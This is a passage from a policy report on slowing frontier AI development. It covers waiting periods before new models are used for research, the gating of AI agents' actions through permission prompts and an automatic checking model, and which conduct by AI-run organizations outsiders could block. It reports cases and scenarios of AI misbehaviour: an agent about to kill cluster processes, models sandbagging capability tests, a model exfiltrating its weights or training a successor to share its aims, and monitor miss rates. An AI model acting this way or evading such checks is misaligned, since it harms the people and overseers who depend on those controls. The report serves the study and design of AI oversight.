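| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The estimates differ mostly because they measure the delay at different milestones. If the lower end of Lifland's range is for the 60-day wait, that wait delays the automation of AI research by about 60 days, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 106 days, and superintelligence by 126 days. The delays from the 14-day wait also increase from each milestone to the next, but both sets of figures come from the same simulation, so neither independently confirms the other.

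Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the rule stays in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, the older model that continues the research during each wait is only slightly behind the newest one.

### How a 60-day wait can cost more than 60 days

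A simplified example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose a company has model A and wants to build B, C, D, E and F in turn. Each takes 120 days of research at the speed A makes possible, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The company finishes the models on these days:

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C | 180 | 187 | 210 |
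| D | 210 | 224 | 270 |
| E | 225 | 246 | 300 |
| F | 232.5 | 260.5 | 330 |

With a 60-day wait, the company finishes B on day 120 but cannot use it until day 180, so it begins work on C with A. By day 180 it has done half the work, and it finishes the rest with B in 30 days. C is 30 days late rather than 60 because the company kept working with A during the wait.

The company then builds all of D with B, since it can't use C until day 270. D is 60 days late, and F is 97.5 days late. Each late model delays the next one, and the company has to wait again before using each new model.

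The 14-day wait delays F by 28 days, twice its length, while the 60-day wait delays F by about 1.6 times its length, because the long waits overlap more. For example, when the company finishes E on day 300, D still has 30 days to wait. Gould and Bostock's estimates show a similar pattern, with a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait (2.6 times its length) and 126 days for a 60-day wait (2.1 times).

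The lag equation gives a similar result. If capability would double every 126 days without a wait, a 60-day wait adds about 53 days each time capability rises about 2.7-fold, so more distant milestones are delayed more.

Häggström made a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait. He assumed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI beyond human control and that all progress would stop during each wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half of that, probably in large part because their simulated company keeps working with its older models. Häggström warns that six generations may be far too many, which would make the delay shorter.

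### Why a late training run costs so little

Anthropic's six-week delay is three times as long as its 14-day wait, but Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the simulation makes this figure slightly too low.

The training delay happens once, whereas the 14-day wait applies to every new model that advances the frontier. In the example above, suppose the company waited 60 days before using B but never had to wait again. C, D, E and F would all be 30 days late, so the delay would not grow from one model to the next.

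Researchers also keep improving their methods while the large training run is on hold. They can test ideas on smaller models and, in January, apply the ones that work to the large run. Suppose better methods double the efficiency of training every six months. With six weeks of improvements, the company would get about 17% more out of the same chips, so the delayed model would be better than the one it would have started training in November.

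Anthropic still loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would have made their work 5% faster, the loss is about two days of research. (That is only an illustration of how the number could be so small. The simulation is more complicated.)

Improvements that build up unused while training is paused are called a software overhang. When training resumes, they speed up progress for a while, which makes up some of the lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which mainly considers limits on training compute, describes two extreme cases. In one, a company that stops its largest training runs for a year ends up a year behind. In the other, it catches up completely soon after it resumes.

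AI Impacts expects the answer to be somewhere in between. A company learns from each large run how to do the next, so it can't simply skip a few. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research, so a company that goes without them for long loses some of these benefits. Six weeks is probably too short for these losses to matter much, which is consistent with an estimate that companies would catch up almost completely.

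In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considered making the wait block a model's further training as well as its use, but rejected this partly because it would create an overhang. Blocking training would also give companies a reason to submit fewer versions of a model for testing, since each submission would hold up their work.

If the wait applies only to using models, the company still accumulates newer ones that it can't yet use for research. If Congress suddenly repealed a 60-day rule, the company could switch at once to a model about 60 days newer. Shortening the wait in stages would spread out that jump.

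Amodei considers the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company that finishes a model six weeks late could lose customers to a competitor even if the delay barely postpones dangerous AI. Amodei also says the delay helped Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If so, the delay may have been more valuable than a slowdown of two or three days suggests.

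### How reliable are the figures?

Lifland describes his estimates as medians with high uncertainty. Small changes to the simulation can move its dates a long way. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result will be valuable in real use. In the AI Futures simulation, AI's research judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but ronbodkin used half a standard deviation for this one kind of judgment. That moved the date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

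The 20-month difference is four times the longest delay in Lifland's estimates. A simulation could have the wrong date for a milestone and still be right about how far a wait would postpone it. But the date and the delay both depend on how much faster research becomes as models improve, which nobody has measured well.

The figures for later milestones have a further weakness, because the simulation treats the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field as more AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many skeptics dispute this. They expect progress to depend on outside factors such as collecting data in other fields. If a company needed a year to gather data from hospitals and law firms, a wait in its AI research might overlap with that year and add no delay. The two-month estimate for automating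 AI research doesn't depend on this step, so it is somewhat more reliable than the estimates of 3.5 to 5 months and 126 days.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

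software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here includes the work of AI models. If a wait made research labor 20% less productive and compute stayed the same, progress would slow by about 12%. A company could offset some of that slowdown by adding compute. Tadepalli concludes that his result favors rules that limit compute.

Anthropic's trial could provide better evidence if the company measured how much its researchers accomplish with the older model during the wait for the new one. Two weeks is a short time to measure research output, though several rounds might give a usable average.

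### Which model has to wait?

Lifland assumes that every small improvement has to wait, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of a model at different stages, and each may be only slightly better than the one before. A company could argue that none of them is a significant advance.

annawang has worked out a rule for this. A company would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. It could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. Continued training would not count as use. Because any change to the weights changes the hash, the company couldn't start the clock with an early version and then swap in a better one.

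The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so gains from small updates would add up. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A company that wrongly said a model wasn't covered would pay a penalty.

If a company filed a new checkpoint every day under a 60-day rule, it would always do its research with a model that was 60 days old. Lifland's estimate assumes roughly this. If the company had to file only for major new versions, it could use the checkpoints in between immediately, and the delay would be shorter.

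A rule based on a model's age also leaves the company free to improve the older model with better tools. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, offer a definition based on capability that would close this gap. With a lag of X months, a company could use only AI that was no more capable than what it had trained X months earlier. Someone would have to measure capability, and a company might deliberately make its models do badly on the tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and checking whether its performance jumps.

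### Which work counts as improving a successor?

Once an auditor knows which model the waiting period covers, someone still has to decide what the company's staff may do with it during that time. Designing a new training method clearly counts as AI research and booking a flight doesn't, but some tasks are harder to classify. If an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in the software that assigns jobs to the company's chips, the fix helps customers get answers faster and also helps the next training run finish sooner.

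In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) draw a similar line for their proposed limit on research compute. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, including generating or filtering training data, even if it also makes AI safer. The engineer's bug fix would count under this definition. They admit that they can't define the category crisply and that it has many edge cases. They propose that AI and people together classify a company's work, and that an outside auditor check the result.

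Auditing mistakes could be more serious under a wait than under a compute limit. If an auditor misclassifies 2% of a company's computing work, the company exceeds its compute limit by only a little. But a new model might need very little compute to produce an idea that makes the next model much better, so the same mistake could defeat much of the wait's purpose.

Safety work is hard to separate for the same reason. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful to customers, and a technique for finding a model's hidden flaws can help researchers fix them and improve its performance. Anthropic's exception for safety work therefore requires someone at the company to decide which purpose a project serves.

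Lifland and colleagues would ideally allow testing, safety research and monitoring during the wait, but would drop these exceptions if companies exploited them. They also suggest requiring companies to publish the results of a set share of their safety research and banning the rest. A company that used this research to make its models more capable would then also help its competitors. But researchers might avoid the company's newest methods in their safety work to keep those methods secret, which could make the results less useful.

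Anthropic's promise lets it sell a new model immediately, so a competitor could buy access and use the model for its own AI research while Anthropic's researchers waited. Amodei's proposed law seems to forbid this, because it restricts what anyone may do with the model, but the seller or an auditor would have to monitor customers' use to enforce it. elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only inside the company from uniform lags that also cover outside use.

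### Is it long enough?

Lifland supports the wait as a first step and calls even the 14-day version non-negligible. He also sees value in practicing the technique before it matters more. A company that has already decided what counts as AI research, and dealt with a few hard cases, could probably lengthen the wait much faster than one starting from nothing.

Lifland and colleagues had suggested a similar rule in August, with a lag of perhaps nine months. They point out that the rule has its largest effect when AI progress is fastest, which is when they think progress is most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The lag would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably get to use each model before it helped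 build the next, which would give society more time to respond.

Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on how much time safety work needs. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay is about a third of a year. If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The multiple is lower for longer waits, so the required wait is probably longer.

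Lifland thinks the world needs many years, because he doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in a year or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Häggström thinks Anthropic should consider abandoning the project altogether, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard Anthropic is working towards woefully inadequate. If they are right about the danger, four months is a modest gain, though it may still be useful if governments use it for something more durable.

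### The case against slowing down

Other critics don't want AI development to slow down at all. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge, fragile boom in investment. A pause could end the boom, which would be hard to restart. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive today would eventually die without it.

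Even someone who accepts that argument could support a 60-day wait, which is much milder than a pause. Companies could still train new models and, if the rule allowed it, sell them immediately, so they would have new products to show investors. But the wait could frighten investors if they saw it as the first of many restrictions. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly distinguishes between stopping AI progress and adjusting its speed. He thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume later from a worse position.

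A more common objection is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American models are about four to eight months ahead. A four-month delay could erase a four-month lead if Chinese companies kept the same pace. The group doesn't expect them to, because much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up even if American development stopped.

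Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is compute, with about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Waiting to use new models wouldn't reduce the US supply of chips. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed and China could buy many more chips.

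## Can the actions of AI agents be gated one at a time?

A wait before using a new model for research would apply to a few models a year. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using other software, takes a long series of much smaller actions. If a company gated each action, it wouldn't have to decide in advance which model or project was dangerous, but the number of actions would make this difficult.

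### How much agents do now

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which someone reviews before the change takes effect. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, or about 42 a second. That was over 40% of the site's total, up from 17% in March (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

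The share is higher at AI companies. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its own software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, with engineers approving the generated code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

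Figures on how many agents run at once are less complete. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers often run several sessions at once, and that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and where the compute goes, which may provide better figures.

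Most agents still work alone only briefly. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that only the top 0.1% ran for more than an hour. But some companies leave agents working overnight, and the models can handle longer jobs than most people give them. By June, METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

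### The arithmetic of review

If 300 engineers each run three or four agents, their company has about 1,000 agents. Suppose each agent works around the clock and takes one consequential action an hour, such as deleting data or changing a system that customers use. That makes 24,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each gets through 240 in an eight-hour shift, so the company needs 100 reviewers to check every action, or one reviewer if only 1% of the actions need review.

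However, that one reviewer works only one shift a day, so an action that comes up just after it ends waits 16 hours for an answer. To cover the whole day, the company needs three reviewers, each with nothing to review for about two-thirds of the shift. Three reviewers are still far cheaper than 100, provided someone or something can pick the right 1% of actions beforehand.

Software firms already have a gate of this kind in code review, and it slows them down. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise as much, because reviews took longer and more changes were sent back for revision. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. The company now has a Claude model read every proposed change first, and estimates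 that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

A fixed wait without a reviewer would constrain the company much less. Suppose an agent takes a step every ten seconds, and a rule delays each step by a minute. Each step depends on the one before, so a job of 360 steps takes seven hours instead of one. But a waiting agent uses hardly any compute, so a company with enough separate jobs could run seven times as many agents and finish as many jobs a day as before.

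### What became of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swap the command in one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline developers call approval fatigue.

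Such fatigue would be a problem for the 100 reviewers, who would each see 240 actions a shift. Suppose 24 of the day's 24,000 actions are dangerous. If the reviewers did no better than tired testers, they would catch about one. Dedicated reviewers with two minutes for each action would probably do better than programmers trying to finish other work. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

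People review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. A company might get more from its reviewers by having them judge one plan instead of the 200 commands that carry it out, though a plan can't show every command the agent will run.

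Many users had stopped approving actions one at a time anyway. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had set up standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### Letting software choose

In August, Anthropic made an automatic check of Claude Code's actions the default for new sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do edits inside the user's project, since the user can review and undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project, go to a second AI model, which allows or blocks them.

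The checking model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Within Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

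The check uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions and a slower second stage to reconsider them. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its employees' agents. The table applies the error rates from that test to the 24,000 daily actions, again assuming that 24 are dangerous and that a person spends two minutes on each action the software stops.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
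| Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms a day | About 2,040 | About 96 |
| Dangerous actions missed a day | 1 or 2 | About 4 |
| Reviewers needed | 9 | 1, for half a shift |

With both stages, the software stops about 0.5% of the actions, and about one in six of those is dangerous. So software can pick out a small share of the actions that contains most of the dangerous ones. Eight more reviewers would catch two or three more dangerous actions a day, if they stayed alert through about 2,000 false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one missed action can do.

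The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The check did somewhat better in the experiment with the testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) probably hasn't thought about whether the agent may overwrite the project's history. A list of risky commands can't show what the user has agreed to, because one user may want a command that would be a disaster for another. Anthropic still recommends careful human review where the stakes are high, as they can be with changes to live systems.

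Checking each action may also become less reliable as models change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach. They found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

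### Three gates on continuous flows

Finance has gated streams of small acts for years, at speeds no human reviewer could match.

| Gate | What it does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| IEX stock exchange | Delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds | Stops fast traders from using out-of-date prices |
| US brokers' pre-trade checks | Reject orders that break preset limits | Prevents ruinous or mistaken trading |
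| UK payment holds | Let a bank delay a suspicious payment, up to four business days after the order | Gives the bank time to look into suspected fraud |

IEX delays orders by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled optical fiber. Some orders waiting on the exchange have prices that follow the best price across all American exchanges. When that price moves, a very fast trader could see the change before IEX does and trade with IEX's customers at the old price. The delay gives IEX time to update its customers' prices, because the updates don't go through the coil.

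A wait of 350 microseconds is enough because it only has to be longer than the time IEX needs to learn of a price change and react. Like any fixed wait on independent acts, it barely affects trading volume. Traders can also use exchanges without a delay, but this doesn't defeat the purpose of the wait, which is only to protect orders on IEX.

The American checks reject orders instead of delaying them. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 requires brokers with access to an exchange to automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker generally has to control these checks itself and can't leave them to the customer.

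A software failure at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, shows why the limits matter. On August 1, 2012, the firm started using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Old code on that server began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million.

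The rule already applied to Knight, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Checking each order's size would not have been enough, because the combined orders ruined the firm, and a person approving them one by one would have seen nothing odd about most of them. An automatic check on the running total could have stopped the trading early.

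British banks need more time because they have to investigate suspicious payments. Until October 2024, a bank generally had to complete a customer's payment by the end of the next business day. It may now hold a payment within the UK for up to three business days longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and it must tell the customer why. Software screens the payments, and staff look into the few that it flags. They may call a customer who believes she is paying her builder and persuade her to check the account number with him. Banks have a strong reason to use this power because they must now reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 each.

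All three gates sit on a channel that the action has to use. An order can't reach IEX without going through the coil, and money can't leave an account without going through the bank. Software handles every item, so people deal with the exceptions at most. Each gate also has one narrow job. A broker's check, for example, tests only whether a trade breaks preset limits, not whether it is wise or good for the economy.

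An AI agent has to call its model to decide what to do next, and other software then carries out the command, so a company can check each action at either point. The registration check that Hadfield proposes for buyers could also take place at the call to the model. But the broker and the bank are separate from the customer whose acts they check, and the law holds them responsible. An AI company that runs its own model on its own computers also runs the check, and can loosen it when the check gets in the way.

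The narrow purpose is harder to copy. Anthropic's check has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data outside or switching off logging. A general rule against "dangerous actions" would leave it unclear what the checking model should block. Specific rules work better, but they only cover kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

### When no single step does the harm

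Some harm consists of many steps that are harmless one at a time. Suppose agents at an AI-run lender decide 10,000 loan applications a month. Many are close calls that a careful loan officer could reasonably decide either way, but in these cases the agents nearly always refuse people from one part of town and approve similar people from elsewhere. A reviewer would let each refusal through, whether they had two minutes to look at it or an hour. The unfairness shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions, and even then no particular refusal is the one that should have been stopped.

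A running total can help when the harm adds up to a number, as Knight's did. The mining rule that counted acres of disturbed land worked the same way. But someone has to know in advance what to count, and every step has to go through a place where it gets counted. Anthropic's check covers an agent's earlier actions in the same session and work that one agent hands to another. That helps with steps that belong to one job, but it wouldn't reveal a pattern spread across the separate jobs of 1,000 agents.

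AI research can also advance in small steps. Suppose agents make 100 edits to a company's training software, and each edit makes training 1% more efficient. Together, the edits make training about 2.7 times as efficient, yet a reviewer would have no special reason to stop any particular one. Delaying each edit by a day doesn't help much either if the edits don't depend on one another, because the agents make just as many and the last one takes effect only a day later.

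## Which dangerous conduct by AI-run organizations could be gated?

An AI-run organization could do a lot of harm in steps too small for any reviewer to stop, but it would also take larger steps, such as buying 100,000 chips, taking over a competitor or ordering DNA for a laboratory. Most of these need a seller, a bank or a builder outside the organization, so a government can require that outsider to refuse to take part.

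The table sorts fifteen kinds of conduct by how well they meet the seven conditions for a gate. The conditions are about whether an act can be named, dated, seen and traced, whether someone has the power to refuse it, whether it has ungated substitutes, and whether the harm comes afterwards. The third column gives the condition most in doubt.

| Conduct | Gateable? | Condition most in doubt | Reason |
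|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or building large amounts of compute | Likely | Substitutes | Big data centers are hard to hide, but small rentals add up |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Likely | Power to refuse | The supplier sees the sequence before shipping, but not every supplier checks it |
| Buying a company | Likely | Substitutes | The deal has a closing date, but the buyer may hire the staff instead |
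| Building a plant | Likely | Power to refuse | Construction is slow and visible, but a company may start without its permit |
| Making a large payment | Likely | Substitutes | A bank can hold the transfer, but the payer may split it or use another channel |
| Fielding weapons | Likely | Power to refuse | Weapons take time to build and deliver, but an armed force may answer to nobody who objects |
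| Training a successor model | Only with inside access | Visibility | The training run has a first day, but outsiders can't tell what the chips are computing |
| Putting a new model to internal use | Only with inside access | Date | A company can give staff access all at once or in many small steps |
| Copying model weights elsewhere | Only with inside access | Visibility | The file has to cross the company's own network, where outsiders can't see it |
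| Persuasion and lobbying | Hardly | Date | A campaign consists of thousands of ordinary conversations |
| Gathering information | Hardly | Name | Reading looks the same whatever the reader plans to do |
| Writing software | Hardly | Name | Programmers write harmful and harmless code in the same way |
| Bargaining | Hardly | Timing of harm | A rule can delay the contract, but any threats come during the talks |
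| Internal research | Hardly | Visibility | A new idea may need nothing from outside the organization |
| Making others dependent on the organization | Hardly | Timing of harm | Customers gain from each sale, and the danger appears once they can't leave |

An AI-run firm's speed doesn't help it much with the conduct that could probably be gated, because it still has to wait for someone else to ship the chips or make the transfer. The seller can also refuse an order without knowing whether a person or an AI system placed it.

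A company needs no outside help to train a model on chips it already owns. Regulators can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, as Hadfield points out, but they can't do that with a model that never leaves the company. A government that wants to gate training, internal use or the copying of weights therefore needs inspectors inside the company, or records that the company can't alter.

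A company can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief, or the model itself, would need about 23 days to send out the whole file, which gives guards time to notice. In an AI-run organization, AI systems would probably manage the network too, so an inspector would have to check that none of them had raised the limit.

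Dependence is hard to gate even though each step towards it is easy to see. Suppose an AI-run company offers hospitals free software for scheduling operations. Each contract has a date and a hospital that can refuse it, so a rule could delay every contract by 60 days. But the thousandth contract looks just like the first, and every hospital has a good reason to sign. The danger appears only when most hospitals can no longer schedule operations without the company. Blocking new contracts at that point would not help the hospitals that already depend on it.

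### A DNA order

Laboratories often buy pieces of DNA made to order from a sequence they send to a supplier. Scientists can join these pieces into genes or even the whole genome of a virus, so the supplier is a natural place to look for dangerous orders.

Suppose an AI-run biotechnology company with a federal research grant orders DNA in late 2027. A policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026 will be fully in force by then. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The company may buy only from a certified supplier, which must first verify the customer's identity. The supplier then screens every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand, for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology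 (NIST) writes the standards for the screening systems and tests them with mock attacks. If the system flags the order, federal authorities such as the FBI receive a report. The supplier must also report any concern it can't resolve and keep its records for at least eight years.

An organization that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The penalty is therefore a reasonable fit for an AI-run company, which might have no human researcher to punish but could still lose its grant.

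A fixed wait would add little to this gate once the supplier had finished checking the order, because a dangerous sequence is no safer after 60 days. The supplier can stop the order because it has something to check the sequence against and can refuse to ship.

The simplest way to avoid the policy is to take no federal money. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. An AI-run company with its own revenue could therefore legally buy from such a supplier. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and each chamber has a bipartisan bill on the subject.

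A wider law would still leave gaps. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order into pieces too short for the policy to cover and buy them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in the same article that scientists can also alter DNA without having it built from scratch, and that the policy applies only within the United States.

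She also worries about benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use. That moves the gate from the supplier into the machine. But the rule applies only to new machines, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back those they have already sold.

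A screening requirement that applies only in the United States may still influence foreign suppliers, because they want American customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

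Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through.

The secrecy is important because buyers could otherwise avoid the suppliers that screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being stopped. If suppliers only refuse flagged orders, the buyer can try again elsewhere and will succeed after about four attempts on average. If the first flagged order always leads to an arrest, 72% of such buyers never get their DNA. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the gate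 by ordering from one of them. An AI-run organization could probably compare suppliers faster than a human buyer, so it would gain more from any public list of their practices.

### A two-year influence campaign

Suppose a country limits how much compute a company may own, and an AI-run company wants the limit repealed. For two years its agents write studies, answer journalists' questions, advise legislators' staff and sponsor local charities. The company also sells an AI assistant that ten million people use, and the assistant describes the limit a little less favorably than it otherwise would. Public support for the limit falls from 60% to 45%, and the legislature repeals it.

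Companies have run campaigns like this without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

A government would struggle to say which act it should have held back. A ban on "undue influence" would also threaten ordinary advertising and citizens' complaints to legislators. American courts strongly presume that advance restraints on speech are unconstitutional, so the United States could hardly require a permit for each study or interview. The campaign also has no first day from which a waiting period could run. Much of it happens in private conversations between the assistant and its users, and the rest reaches the public through charities, journalists and researchers, who may not know that they are helping.

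Some of these people could refuse, but the company can easily replace them. If one newspaper turns down an article, another may take it. The harm also builds up before anyone would think to step in. By the time of the vote, most of the people who changed their minds will have done so months earlier.

Existing rules mainly cover money and formal contacts with officials. American law bans corporations from donating directly to a federal candidate's campaign. The ban works because a donation has an amount, a date and a recipient who can return it. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010), corporations may spend as much as they like on their own political advertising. They generally have to disclose this spending, but they don't have to wait before they spend.

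The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 also allows lobbying to begin before it is disclosed. A lobbyist has up to 45 days to register after first contacting an official or being hired to do so, and then files quarterly reports. The Act defines a lobbyist as a paid individual who spends a certain share of their time lobbying. An AI agent isn't an individual and receives no pay, so it is unclear whether a company whose AI agents did all its lobbying would have to register. Articles and speeches meant for the public don't count as lobbying contacts.

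One American lobbying rule is a fixed waiting period. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, and former House members may not for one year. During that time they can still join a lobbying firm and advise colleagues on whom to call and what to say, so the rule delays their own lobbying calls but not the use of what they know.

Rules based on spending will probably catch less as AI makes persuasion cheaper. Suppose a company once needed 200 writers and lobbyists for a political campaign, at $150,000 a year each, or $30 million in all. If AI agents can do the same work for $1 million of computing, the company spends a thirtieth as much on the same campaign. It may not even record that $1 million as political spending, because the same agents also answer customers' questions.

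### Catastrophe without a decisive event

The influence campaign ended in a vote, but some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe in which no single decision is as important as that vote.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, caused by superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

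She illustrates the slow path with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, automation has destroyed nearly 40% of older jobs, and badly secured household devices have given attackers a way into critical systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrusted governments can't organize a response.

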